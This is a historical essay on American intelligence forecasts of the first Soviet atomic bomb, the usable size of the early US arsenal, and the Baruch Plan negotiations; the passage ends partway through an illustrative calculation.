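The analysts based their earliest dates for a Soviet bomb on American experience. Fermi's reactor had started in December 1942, and the Trinity test followed thirty-one and a half months later. In June 1947 they assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage of a small experimental reactor and would continue at the American pace. Thirty-one months from June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called "the absolute lower limit". They later thought the reactor had started in the middle or second half of 1947. Counting from the end of that period gives the mid-1950 date they repeated until Joe-1.

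The Soviet project took almost exactly as long as the American one to get from first reactor to first test, although Steury writes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for it. If the analysts had known that F-1 started on 25 December 1946 and had added the American interval, they would have arrived at 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. Their earliest date was wrong mainly because they thought the reactor had started at least six months later than it did.

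The Bitterfeld evidence contained a clue to the right starting date. In November 1946 the Soviet authorities sent the plant purity requirements based on theory alone, and in February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later attributed the change to the F-1 reactor starting up two months before, but at the time he and his colleagues thought the new figures came from experiments with a mock-up about a tenth the size of a reactor.

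The three years between the earliest date and the most probable one seem to have been an allowance for delay. Lowenhaupt explains that engineers first estimate the minimum time a job will take and then how far it will slip. The analysts had some grounds for expecting delay, since they believed export controls were keeping equipment from Soviet plants, and Hillenkoetter told Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947. The American pace was also a sensible minimum, because, as Gordin notes, no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. But the Soviet project was already late when the analysts first looked at it, and they assumed it would fall another three years behind.

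### Heavy water and spies

By 1949 the analysts had strong evidence that the Soviet Union was working on heavy-water reactors, but the plutonium for its first bomb came from a graphite reactor. In a note on the estimate of 1 July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that the government had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. It had "not even low grade rumors" that the Soviet Union was making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor. The analysts believed that if the Soviet Union was using only heavy-water reactors, it could not have a bomb before mid-1951. They kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they could not rule out graphite and had signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. They thought the Soviet Union might have built that plant before it had any plutonium to extract, as the United States had done during the war.

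The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* points out that the plutonium for Joe-1 came from a graphite reactor. The calcium could also have helped reveal this. Graphite reactors need purer uranium than heavy-water reactors do, and the calcium was pure enough to make it. A country that planned to use only heavy water had little reason to pay for such purity. Lowenhaupt thinks he and his colleagues missed this clue because the United States, having learned to make very pure uranium, used it in both types of reactor.

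The forecasters also left out espionage. According to Steury, the CIA's analysts did not believe the Soviet Union had gained anything from its spies in the Manhattan Project, and they still held this view in July 1950, months after Fuchs confessed. Gordin thinks Groves, who knew the most about the spying, did not consider it either. The forecasters could not have known how much Fuchs and Hall had passed on, but they could have allowed for some help. They also did not allow for the Smyth Report or for the advantage of knowing a bomb would work.

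The forecasters probably also misjudged when the Soviet work began. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a study by two researchers at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the air force. Using Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress, they found that Soviet atomic work began at about the same time as the American work and continued through most of the war. Anyone in Washington could have read the same journals before 1949. The journals would have shown how much Soviet physicists knew before the war, but not how soon the country would have enough uranium for a reactor.

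### Five years until what?

Forecasters predicted different events. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a Soviet bomb to reach "the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953, with a stockpile by 1956. Taken literally, this was a good forecast. Burr (2009) writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. But by 1948 analysts were giving almost the same dates for the completion of the first bomb, even though completing one bomb takes much less time than setting up production. This change in wording may explain some of the error.

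Gordin argues that "five years" came to mean five years from whenever the person was speaking. Someone who predicted in 1945 that the monopoly would last five more years might predict the same in 1947 and 1949. Agreement on the number also made it look more reliable than it was, because people had reached it by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning.

The CIA's forecasts fit this description less well. In October 1946 the agency gave 1953 as the latest date for a first Soviet bomb, and in August 1949 it still gave 1953 as the most probable date, so the time remaining had shrunk from about seven years to four. The date in its 1948 estimate happened to be five years away. The agency's analysts came closer to making the opposite mistake, keeping a date that had rested on little evidence from the start.

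Conflicting Soviet statements did not help settle the question. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the atomic bomb "has long ceased to be a secret". Two weeks earlier another Soviet leader, Andrei Zhdanov, had called the American monopoly temporary, which implied that it still existed. The Soviet government had reason to hint at a bomb it did not have, to discourage an American attack.

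### Did secret information make the forecasts worse?

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect the monopoly to last longer, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate. His explanation is that Groves, unlike most physicists, knew how hard it had been to build the plants and knew that the Combined Development Trust controlled nearly all the uranium then being mined, both of which suggested a long monopoly.

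The pattern is real but has exceptions, which matter with only about a dozen forecasters. Bush and Conant had seen almost everything, and their guess was one of the earliest. Bethe had worked at the centre of Los Alamos and guessed 1951, while Laurence, an outsider by comparison, guessed 1952, the same year as Compton's lower figure. Knowledge of ore and industry in particular seems to have pushed the guesses later. The CIA's analysts studied both for three years and ended up with a later date than most of the physicists.

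Gordin doubts that the physicists were right for the right reasons. The problems Groves had foreseen, especially the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry, were the ones that most delayed the Soviet bomb. Gordin thinks Groves was wrong because he judged what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances and did not allow for Stalin's power to take what the project needed from his own population and from the countries his army occupied.

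Groves's testimony supports this reading. In October 1945 he said that the time would depend on how hard the other country tried and might be as little as five years. That gives October 1950, which is closer to the actual date than Szilard's estimate or that of Bethe and Seitz. Groves had a fairly good idea of how long an all-out effort would take, but he did not believe the Soviet Union could make one. He was also wrong to think that a Soviet project carried out in secret would take 15 or 20 years. Beria's police ran the project in secret and supplied much of its labour.

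The physicists deserve somewhat more credit than Gordin gives them. Bethe and Seitz considered more than the physics, and their estimate was only about two years too late. Spies and captured German uranium could explain that error, so the forecast may have been a good estimate of how long the Soviet Union would have needed without either. But the two physicists may instead have underestimated the industrial difficulties and Stalin's ability to overcome them by similar amounts, and a single forecast is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

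### Alert 112

The air force prepared for the possibility that the Soviet Union would test a bomb sooner than analysts predicted. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, assigned the Army Air Forces to watch for foreign atomic explosions. Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the early results of tracking German scientists encouraged the air force to start two years before anyone expected a test. An interim detection network was not operating routinely until the spring of 1949, so the United States might not have noticed if the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1947, as its first plan required.

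On 3 September 1949 a WB-29, a weather-reconnaissance version of the B-29, was flying from Misawa in Japan to Alaska when it picked up the radioactive dust that set off the 112th alert. The air force sent more aircraft to collect samples. A private company, Tracerlab, analysed the debris, and Los Alamos examined a sample independently. Its chemists found that most of the radioactivity came from fission products, the lighter atoms left when nuclei split, and that these were probably no more than a month old.

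Other evidence soon supported this conclusion. The navy, which had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April, found fission products in it. The Americans warned London that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and British aircraft found more fission products there. Without the warning they might have missed the air, because their next routine flight was not until 14 September. Weather forecasters traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. The debris showed that the bomb had used plutonium surrounded by uranium.

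On 9 September Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the northern Pacific. Hillenkoetter's first explanation was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to Burr in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Bush and Oppenheimer were among the experts who reviewed and accepted the evidence. Yet on 20 September, three days before Truman's public announcement, Hillenkoetter's analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb.

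### How Washington took the news

The Soviet government had wanted to keep the test secret and did not know that the United States could detect it. It responded to Truman by claiming to have had the weapon since 1947. Well-informed people in Washington suspected that this claim was propaganda, the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* reported at the time.

On 29 September Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", referring mainly to ore estimates based on old geology. But on 17 October Hillenkoetter told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," and described the error as a few months. He was measuring from mid-1950, the CIA's earliest date for a Soviet bomb, which was about ten months off. Senator McMahon, the committee's chairman,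 then read out the most probable date, which was off by nearly four years. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviet Union could have found the best method without some help, and Hillenkoetter pointed to the quality of Soviet science. A few months later Fuchs was arrested for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

News of the Soviet bomb quickly affected American weapons policy. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) traced the debate over the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, to a memorandum he had sent his fellow atomic energy commissioners after the announcement. In April 1950 NSC 68, an official study, called for a huge increase in military spending, partly because of the Soviet bomb.

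Some analysts now began to overestimate the Soviet Union. In early October 1949 air force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already attack the north-western United States with atomic weapons and return home. The Soviet Union had just exploded its only finished plutonium core, and Burr writes that the air force's judgment had little to do with the actual situation.

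## When the American advantage was large enough to use

The Soviet test ended the monopoly, but a monopoly is not the same as an advantage that a government can use. Whether the United States ever had a usable one can be put as a calculation. Let S be the number of bombs the leader has in stock, d the share that reach their targets, and N the number that must arrive for the leader to achieve its aim. Let R be the damage the rival can do in return, and A the most the leader would accept. The usable window is open while

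S × d ≥ N and R < A.

Conversion speed determines how fast S grows, and catch-up speed determines how soon the rival's atomic bombs start to raise R. The contest between bombers and air defences mostly affects d. N and A are political judgements about what counts as success and how much success is worth.

### The arithmetic of Trojan

Trojan, the war plan of December 1948, called for 133 bombs on target, which gives a value for N. This was a planning figure and doesn't prove that 133 bombs would have won the war. Harmon and colleagues assumed that all of Trojan's bombs would arrive, and still expected that the Soviet Union would not surrender.

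Nobody knew the value of d. In January 1950 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon team of officers and civilian scientists, briefed Truman on a study of Offtackle, Trojan's successor. According to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*, a review of the published study, the group expected 70 to 85 percent of the aircraft carrying atomic bombs to drop them in the intended target area. In 1945, planners had assumed that 48 percent of bombs would be effective after losses and poor aim.

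The table shows the stock size each combination requires and when the United States reached it. The dates are calculated by assuming that the official counts are for 30 June and that the stock grew evenly from one count to the next.

| Bombs that must arrive | If all arrive | If 70 percent arrive | If 48 percent arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 (Army Air Forces' minimum, 1945) | 59, July 1948 | 84, October 1948 | 123, February 1949 |
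| 133 (Trojan) | 133, March 1949 | 190, August 1949 | 277, April 1950 |
| 220 (Offtackle) | 220, November 1949 | 314, August 1950 | 458, July 1951 |

If every bomb arrived, the stock became large enough for Trojan about six months before Joe-1. If only 70 percent arrived, the plan required 190 bombs, and the first official count above that is for 1950. With steady growth from June 1949, the stock would have reached 190 in the last week of August, within days of the Soviet test, but the counts are too coarse to support such a precise date. If the counts were for the end of December instead of June, the stock would have reached 190 in February 1950. Either way, the United States did not have enough bombs for Trojan at a realistic rate of loss until the monopoly was ending or had already ended.

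The value of N is also uncertain. The Rocky Flats review gives Trojan 147 bombs instead of 133, which raises the requirement at 70 percent to 210. Planners tended to ask for more bombs over time, but an early plan described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* called for 196 bombs on only 20 cities when the stock was nine. The United States would have had 196 in about September 1949.

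### Bombers, targets and runways

A shortage of target intelligence could also limit an atomic attack. When the Strategic Air Command (1950) briefed air force commanders that April, it had 512 bombers, half of them equipped to carry atomic bombs. Offtackle's list had grown to 123 targets, but the command had the maps and photographs to attack only 60. It would have had to send reconnaissance aircraft over the other 63 first, and it had about a quarter of the reconnaissance force it thought it needed.

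The first strike would have come six days after the order to begin. About 200 medium bombers would have flown from Britain against 26 target areas, while ten B-36s attacked six more from North America. Most of the medium bombers would have carried no atomic bomb, and would instead have jammed Soviet radar and divided the defenders' attention. Two to four of them would normally have accompanied each aircraft that did carry one. The command expected to attack all the targets within 30 days if its British bases survived, but three of those eight bases had runways too short for B-29s.

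The average bombing error on a crew's first run at an unfamiliar target had fallen from about 5,000 feet to 2,500 in a year, and the command put the destructive radius of its bombs at 5,000 feet. But these were practice runs over American cities, where no one was shooting at the crews.

By 1950 the air force could probably have carried out an attack on the scale of Trojan, which called for 133 bombs, but losses would have made it hard to repeat. In one daylight case, the evaluation group expected the bombers to deliver 153 of Offtackle's 220 bombs in four days and lose 249 aircraft, 55 percent of the force.

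### What the Soviet Union could do in return

Before August 1949 the Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic bombs, but it could invade Western Europe. General Kenney, who had run the Strategic Air Command before LeMay, wrote two days after the April 1950 conference that the officers who attended thought Offtackle "decidedly unrealistic" (Kenney 1950). Almost all of them seemed to expect that the United States would lose Europe, very probably including Britain, if it waited for the Soviet Union to strike first.

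An invasion would have affected both halves of the formula. Losing Western Europe would have been a form of retaliation, and losing British airfields would have reduced the share of bombs delivered. The airfields were poorly protected even against air attack, with a few .50-calibre machine guns as their anti-aircraft defence in April 1950.

A president who was unwilling to risk Western Europe could therefore not have used the American advantage at any point during the monopoly, however many bombs he had. One who thought that Stalin would invade anyway, or that Europe could be liberated afterwards, might have decided differently. But liberation looked unlikely, because Kenney thought another Normandy landing almost inconceivable.

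The Soviet atomic threat grew slowly at first. The Soviet Union had plutonium for three bombs at the end of 1949 and only a handful of deliverable weapons two years later. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) put the stockpile at about 180 weapons by the end of 1953, if the Soviet Union had put all its fissile material into 40-kiloton bombs. The estimate is shaky because there was too little evidence to work out how much uranium the Soviet Union could enrich, so it relies on an average of several guesses.

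The range of Soviet aircraft was a further limit. The main bomber of these years, the Tu-4, was a copy of the B-29. The Army Air Forces study whose high bomb counts Groves (1945) criticised in *Atomic Bomb Production* had found that every possible base within 2,000 miles (the B-29's radius) of an important American target lay in American or friendly territory. Tu-4 crews could have attacked Britain and returned home, but they could have reached most American cities only on one-way missions. Soviet bombers with truly intercontinental range entered service in the mid-1950s.

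| Date | American weapons | Soviet weapons | American lead in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1949 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| End of 1951 | about 640 | a handful deliverable | more than 600 |
| End of 1953 | about 1,440 | about 180 | about 1,260 |
| Mid-1955 | 2,422 | 390 (forecast in 1954) | about 2,030 |

The American figures come from the Department of Energy, and each year-end value is the midpoint between two counts. Even if the CIA's figure for 1953 is too low by half, the American lead in stockpile size was several times larger that year than on the day of Joe-1. The average yield of American bombs also rose, from 25 kilotons in 1949 to about 62 in mid-1953. The American advantage in usable force probably kept growing for at least two or three years after the monopoly ended.

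The American advantage stopped growing before the lead in stockpile size did. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12*, from 1955, describes an American attack in which the Soviet Union would lose 118 of its 134 major cities if every weapon were delivered. By then, however, the Soviet Union had enough bombs to do terrible damage in return. If only one in ten of the 180 Soviet weapons of 1953 had reached an American city, there would have been 18 atomic explosions. The advantage was probably greatest between 1951 and 1953, when the American arsenal was already large and few Soviet bombs could reach the United States.

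### Changing one thing at a time

If the United States had kept its wartime plants running at full speed after August 1945, the three Hanford reactors could have made at most about 20 kilograms of plutonium a month, enough for three Nagasaki-type bombs. Oak Ridge was producing enough uranium for roughly one more bomb a month of the Hiroshima type, which used about 64 kilograms. At that rate the stock would have reached 133 bombs in the spring of 1948, almost a year earlier than it did, but 190 only in June 1949, less than three months earlier. By 1949 the actual programme was building bombs more than twice as fast as the wartime plants could have, because better designs needed less fissile material. A government in a hurry might have adopted those designs sooner, but it would also have worn out its reactors faster, and ore was already barely sufficient.

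A crash programme to build bombs would have achieved much less without one to modify aircraft and train crews. Full production would have yielded about 90 bombs by mid-1947, but the Strategic Air Command then had 22 aircraft able to carry one. At the planners' loss rate of 35 percent per mission, those 22 could have flown about 63 missions in total before the last was shot down (22 ÷ 0.35). With 48 percent of the bombs effective, they would have delivered about 30. Delivering Trojan's 133 at the same rates would have taken about 97 bombers.

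If American production had been the same but the Soviet bomb had not arrived until mid-1953, when the CIA expected it, the window would have opened on the same day. It would then have stayed open without any atomic retaliation for about four years at a delivery rate of 70 percent, and for three at 48 percent. By the end, the United States would have had 1,169 bombs. The extra years would have been valuable only because the arsenal was growing quickly. Between the end of 1945 and mid-1947, the stock grew by about seven bombs a year. At that pace, the United States would have had fewer than 60 bombs in mid-1953, too few for Trojan even after an eight-year monopoly.

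The last change is to suppose that every bomb from 1945 on had yielded a megaton, fifty times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb and close to the average in the American stockpile in 1955. The area that blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, so each bomb would have destroyed about 14 times the area, or 54 square miles instead of the four that planners assumed in 1945. Moscow, at 110 square miles, would have needed three bombs, and most other cities one. Trojan's total would have fallen only from 133 bombs to about 72, because each of its 70 urban areas would still have needed at least one.

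If every bomb had reached its target, this increase in power would have opened the window only six months earlier, in September 1948. It makes a larger difference when many bombs miss, because a megaton bomb destroys its target even when it lands well off the aiming point. Nearly all the 65 percent that survived the defences would have been effective, instead of 48 percent. The United States would then have needed 111 bombs, which it had in January 1949, instead of 277, which it had in April 1950, a gain of sixteen months. The calculation ignores weight, and a B-29 could not have lifted the first megaton bombs that the United States built.

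### Was the advantage decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world. People who use the bomb as a test case for other technologies disagree about whether a four-year lead gave the United States such an advantage.

Those who argue that the advantage was too small to use usually start from the stockpile. The United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and it would have had to deliver them in propeller-driven bombers against an enemy that was acquiring jet fighters. Using every bomb in one attack would also have left it with none to threaten with afterwards.

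One objection is that the stock was small because nobody chose to exploit the lead. The counts would then show only what a demobilising country built, and the right comparison would be with a country that had kept its war economy running and its bombers in service. There is good evidence for part of this. The study sent to Groves in September 1945 noted that there was no approved production programme for atomic bombs. If Wellerstein's reconstruction of Hanford's output is right, the United States had enough plutonium for more than forty Nagasaki-type bombs in April 1947, when it may have had enough parts for only seven. A determined government could have bought explosive castings, modified aircraft and trained assembly teams much sooner. The ore shortage and the swelling of the reactors were harder to overcome, but they were not the reason the stock stood at 13.

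A larger arsenal would have been decisive only if the Soviet Union had given in. Supporters of the reply argue that the United States needed only to make the Soviet government surrender, not to obliterate the country, and that a few bombs on Moscow and the main centres of war production might have been enough. Japan surrendered after two bombs, but it was already close to defeat, while the Soviet Union had the strongest army in Europe and had recently survived the loss of much of its western territory. A Soviet collapse cannot be ruled out, but planning on one would have been reckless.

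The United States could instead have aimed only to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. This would have taken far fewer bombs. A few dropped on the plutonium plant in the Urals could have set the project back by years, so even the 1947 stockpile might have been enough. But the United States would have struggled to find the plant without agents in the Soviet Union, and then to get a bomber to it. Inspectors could have found the plant, but Stalin would have had to admit them, and the United States would again have needed a way to make him give in.

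The United States could probably have had a much stronger arsenal by 1948 if its government had wanted one badly enough, so the 13 bombs of 1947 were probably not the most a four-year lead could produce. But a stronger arsenal would not necessarily have let the United States dominate the Soviet Union, let alone the world.

American officials also did not know that their monopoly would last only four years. Because the arsenal was growing so fast in 1949, anyone who believed the CIA's forecast and wanted to use the advantage had a good reason to wait.

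## The Baruch Plan and the expected length of the monopoly

A government that expects to lose an advantage can try to trade it for something more lasting. From September 1945, American officials discussed trading the atomic monopoly, and in the second half of 1946 they negotiated over it at the United Nations. What they were willing to offer depended partly on how long they expected it to last.

### Four proposals

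*Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace, 1996) recounts that before Hiroshima, Stimson had thought of the bomb as a "master card" for settling the postwar world. Afterwards he changed his mind. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), dated 11 September, proposed a direct offer to Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would also impound the bombs it had, if all three governments promised not to use one in war without the consent of the others. He wanted the offer to come from the United States, with British backing, because he thought the Soviet government would not take a large conference seriously.

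Stimson wrote that the Soviet Union might need four to twenty years to build a bomb, but he thought this mattered much less than whether it would be a willing partner once it had one. He argued that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust and lead to an all-out effort to build the bomb. He suspected that the effort might already have begun, and Stalin had in fact signed the decree for it three weeks earlier.

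His proposal included no inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, criticise it for lacking safeguards or punishments, and report that some of the officials who discussed it thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. In November Vannevar Bush suggested a more cautious sequence, in which countries would first exchange basic science and then accept inspection, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. These stages soon became politically essential. When Secretary of State James Byrnes left the key passages about them out of the proposal he took to Moscow in December, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back.

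The Soviet government agreed in Moscow to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which was separate from the American agency of the same name. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Soviet Union had a veto there, while most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States.

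The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would not work, because if countries could run their own reactors, an inspector would have to judge what they intended to do with the plutonium. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants. A country that ran such a plant itself would be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

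The warning might have been short, because a reactor the size of those at Hanford could make enough plutonium for a Nagasaki-type bomb in about a month, and a seized plant might already hold some. The report also relied on "denaturing", or adding another isotope to reactor fuel to make it harder to use in bombs. Groves and several scientists criticised this as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that later experience did not support the idea.

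Truman chose Baruch to present the American proposal largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the proposed international authority but left mining and refining to private companies, under licence and inspection. He also demanded that violators be punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment, and that a survey of uranium resources be the first step.

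Much of the debate was about the veto, though it probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided.

Gromyko replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. His treaty would ban atomic weapons and require its members to destroy theirs within three months. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, it included no inspections to verify this. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" on those terms.

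| Proposal | American bombs | Soviet obligations | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Production stops and existing bombs are impounded once three governments agree | Stop work on bombs | Mutual promises |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Given up in the last stage, with no date for ending production | Hand mines and dangerous plants to the authority | Left open |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Given up at a late stage | Allow a survey of uranium, then hand over dangerous plants | Punishment without a veto |
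| Gromyko, June 1946 | Destroyed within three months | Promise not to make bombs | National courts, with the veto kept |

### American bombs last

Under the American plan, the international authority would take control of raw materials first, then industrial plants, and finally explosives. The United States would release information in a similar order, keeping secret how to build the bomb until the last stage, and could continue making bombs in the meantime. In a letter accompanying the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee wrote that bomb production would have to stop at some point but left the date to the American government.

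The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its uranium deposits before the United States gave up any bombs. If the Americans disliked what they learned, or had simply learned enough, they would lose little by ending the process. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same criticism to Truman in July 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its progress and of its ore, and that under the plan it would have to show both immediately.

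Inspectors would also have found some of the targets that American planners could not locate. American officers, too, were reluctant to share information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* (1946), written some months before Baruch's speech, advised against exchanging information on raw materials for the time being. Such an exchange might have exposed the secret American and British effort to buy up the world's uranium.

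The United States did plan to share some scientific information in the early stages. Acheson's committee expected the first disclosures to save up to a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The committee considered this a real concession, but it was probably worth very little to Moscow, because Fuchs and Hall had already handed over more than the committee was proposing to release.

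The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record a discussion between Baruch's team and senior officers in New York on 22 August 1946. General Matthew Ridgway said the United States should dispose of its bombs only after every country had proved its good faith through every stage. Groves estimated that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. Admiral Richmond Turner added that the United States had never definitely promised to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had.

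Five years from that meeting was August 1951, two years after Joe-1. If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan and kept to it, the American monopoly would have lasted longer than it did. Stalin would have had to give up a bomb he could test in 1949 in exchange for American disarmament that would come in 1951 at the earliest and that the United States could still have called off.

The Americans had a serious argument for this order. They could punish a cheat only if they kept their bombs until inspection was working. General Lyman Lemnitzer told the meeting that a world without bombs would make it more valuable to get some secretly. One of Baruch's advisers replied that such a world would also have a much longer warning period, since a cheat would have to build its weapons first. The Americans also had few troops left in Europe and were relying on the bomb to offset the Red Army. The Soviet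 order was just as one-sided, since it would have disarmed the United States in three months and left inspection for later.

In November 1945, Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested an arrangement between these two extremes. The United States would keep making bomb material but store it as plain metal bars, and once an international inspection system was working, inspectors could check that the bars were still there. The United States would lose only the ability to attack without a period of preparation, which it hardly had anyway because it kept its bombs in parts. It was therefore already making much of the proposed sacrifice, but it got no diplomatic credit because the state of its arsenal was secret.

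### How long officials thought they had

American officials wrote as if the monopoly would be short and as if it would last, sometimes on the same page. The Joint Chiefs wrote that American pre-eminence "will wane with the passage of time" and that the United States should take all possible action before other countries had bombs. Yet they also advised that "progress should not be hurried" and that the United States should disclose no technical information until it had satisfactory safeguards, which they doubted any inspection system could provide. This caution would have made sense only if there was plenty of time.

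The chiefs' forecast may explain how they could be certain that the monopoly would end and still see no hurry. They expected a great power to need five to seven years to build an atomic bomb if other countries helped it obtain specialised equipment, and fifteen to twenty if they did not. Anyone who expected the Soviet Union to get no such help would have relied on the longer estimate.

| Document | Time until a rival bomb | What it recommended |
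|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | Approach Moscow soon, whatever the number |
| Joint Chiefs, early 1946 | 5–7 years with outside help, 15–20 without | Take the lead while ahead, but disclose nothing technical without safeguards |
| Acheson's committee, March 1946 | 5 years for a capable country, though doubtful | Disclose in stages and leave the end of production open |
| Leahy, June 1946 | No figure | Keep unlimited production until peace treaties are in force and inspection has proved itself |

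Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, came closest to treating the monopoly as an asset that the United States should keep using. He told Baruch that the bomb should be an advantage in negotiating peace treaties with the wartime enemies, and that the United States should accept no limit on production until the Allies had ratified those treaties. The treaty with Japan took effect only in 1952, and there was no final settlement with Germany until 1990. Leahy presumably expected both much sooner, but his condition made arms control depend on treaties whose timing the United States could not control.

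The evidence that negotiators relied on a long monopoly is mostly indirect. No official states outright in these documents that the United States could refuse to compromise because it had twenty years. But the negotiators planned stages of five years or more, left open when production would end, and did not ask what they would do if the Soviet Union tested a bomb partway through. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that officials developed their policy under a general impression that the Soviet bomb was many years away. That conclusion fits Groves, whose forecasts were among the longest, better than it fits Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which warned that the American advantage would disappear, but he also accepted its slow stages.

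Oppenheimer also saw the offer as a way to find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate. According to *Memorandum of Conversation* (Hancock, 1946), he told Baruch's team in April that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system", but he still wanted the United States to make an honourable proposal. The offer could be a good test only if a cooperative Soviet government could accept its terms. Because the plan required the Soviet government to reveal its uranium first, its refusal was weak evidence of how it would have responded to a better offer.

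### Tolman's study and the December vote

In the autumn of 1946 Baruch's team considered making a better offer. Richard Tolman, a physicist who had advised Groves during the war and now advised Baruch, studied whether the United States should stop making bombs while the talks continued. Supporters of a halt argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to believe in American good intentions while the arsenal was growing.

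On 4 October, Tolman advised against immediately stopping bomb manufacture (Wellerstein 2012, *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*). He expected the Soviet Union to claim that production was continuing in secret, or that the United States already had a large stockpile. He thought the first claim might at least help the American case by showing the need for inspection. But he also warned that restarting production later would seriously damage international relations.

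His prediction about the stockpile was reasonable, because an estimate based on the output figures Fuchs had passed on would have been far higher than the real number of bombs. By the official counts, the United States added only four bombs between mid-1946 and mid-1947, so if it had stopped assembling weapons for that year but kept making plutonium, it could have caught up fairly quickly. Wellerstein likewise thinks that halting only the making of weapons would not have changed much, because so few were available at the time.

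Later that month Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, spoke privately with the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev. According to the Department of Energy, Sobolev said his government wanted to follow its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that a halt would "in no way induce the Russians to accept" inspection. This was one conversation with a diplomat who had little authority to depart from Stalin's instructions, so it is better evidence of the official Soviet position than of what Stalin might have accepted.

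The Soviet Union's public position was becoming more flexible. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and Molotov from that autumn. On 12 October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, complained that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto. The timing suggests that Stalin was responding to a propaganda problem, though the cables do not rule out some real interest in an agreement.

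Baruch's team was not looking for a compromise either. At the August meeting his deputy, John Hancock, said there was "no intention whatever of compromising the basic principles of our plan". Groves wanted the talks to show the world that the United States had been fair and patient, so that it would have support for whatever it did after a Soviet refusal.

At the end of December the United Nations commission voted on a report that included Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the Council asked for another report instead of approving this one.

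The talks continued without much hope. Shils recounts in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviet Union rejected a second majority report in September 1947, and that the majority rejected a new Soviet proposal as inadequate. The commission had given up by mid-1948.

### A bargain between two forecasts

An invented example shows how different forecasts can prevent an agreement. Nobody at the time made this calculation. Suppose that one year of monopoly is worth 1 unit to the United States, and that each later year counts for 10 percent less than the year before. A monopoly of n years is then worth

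1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1.

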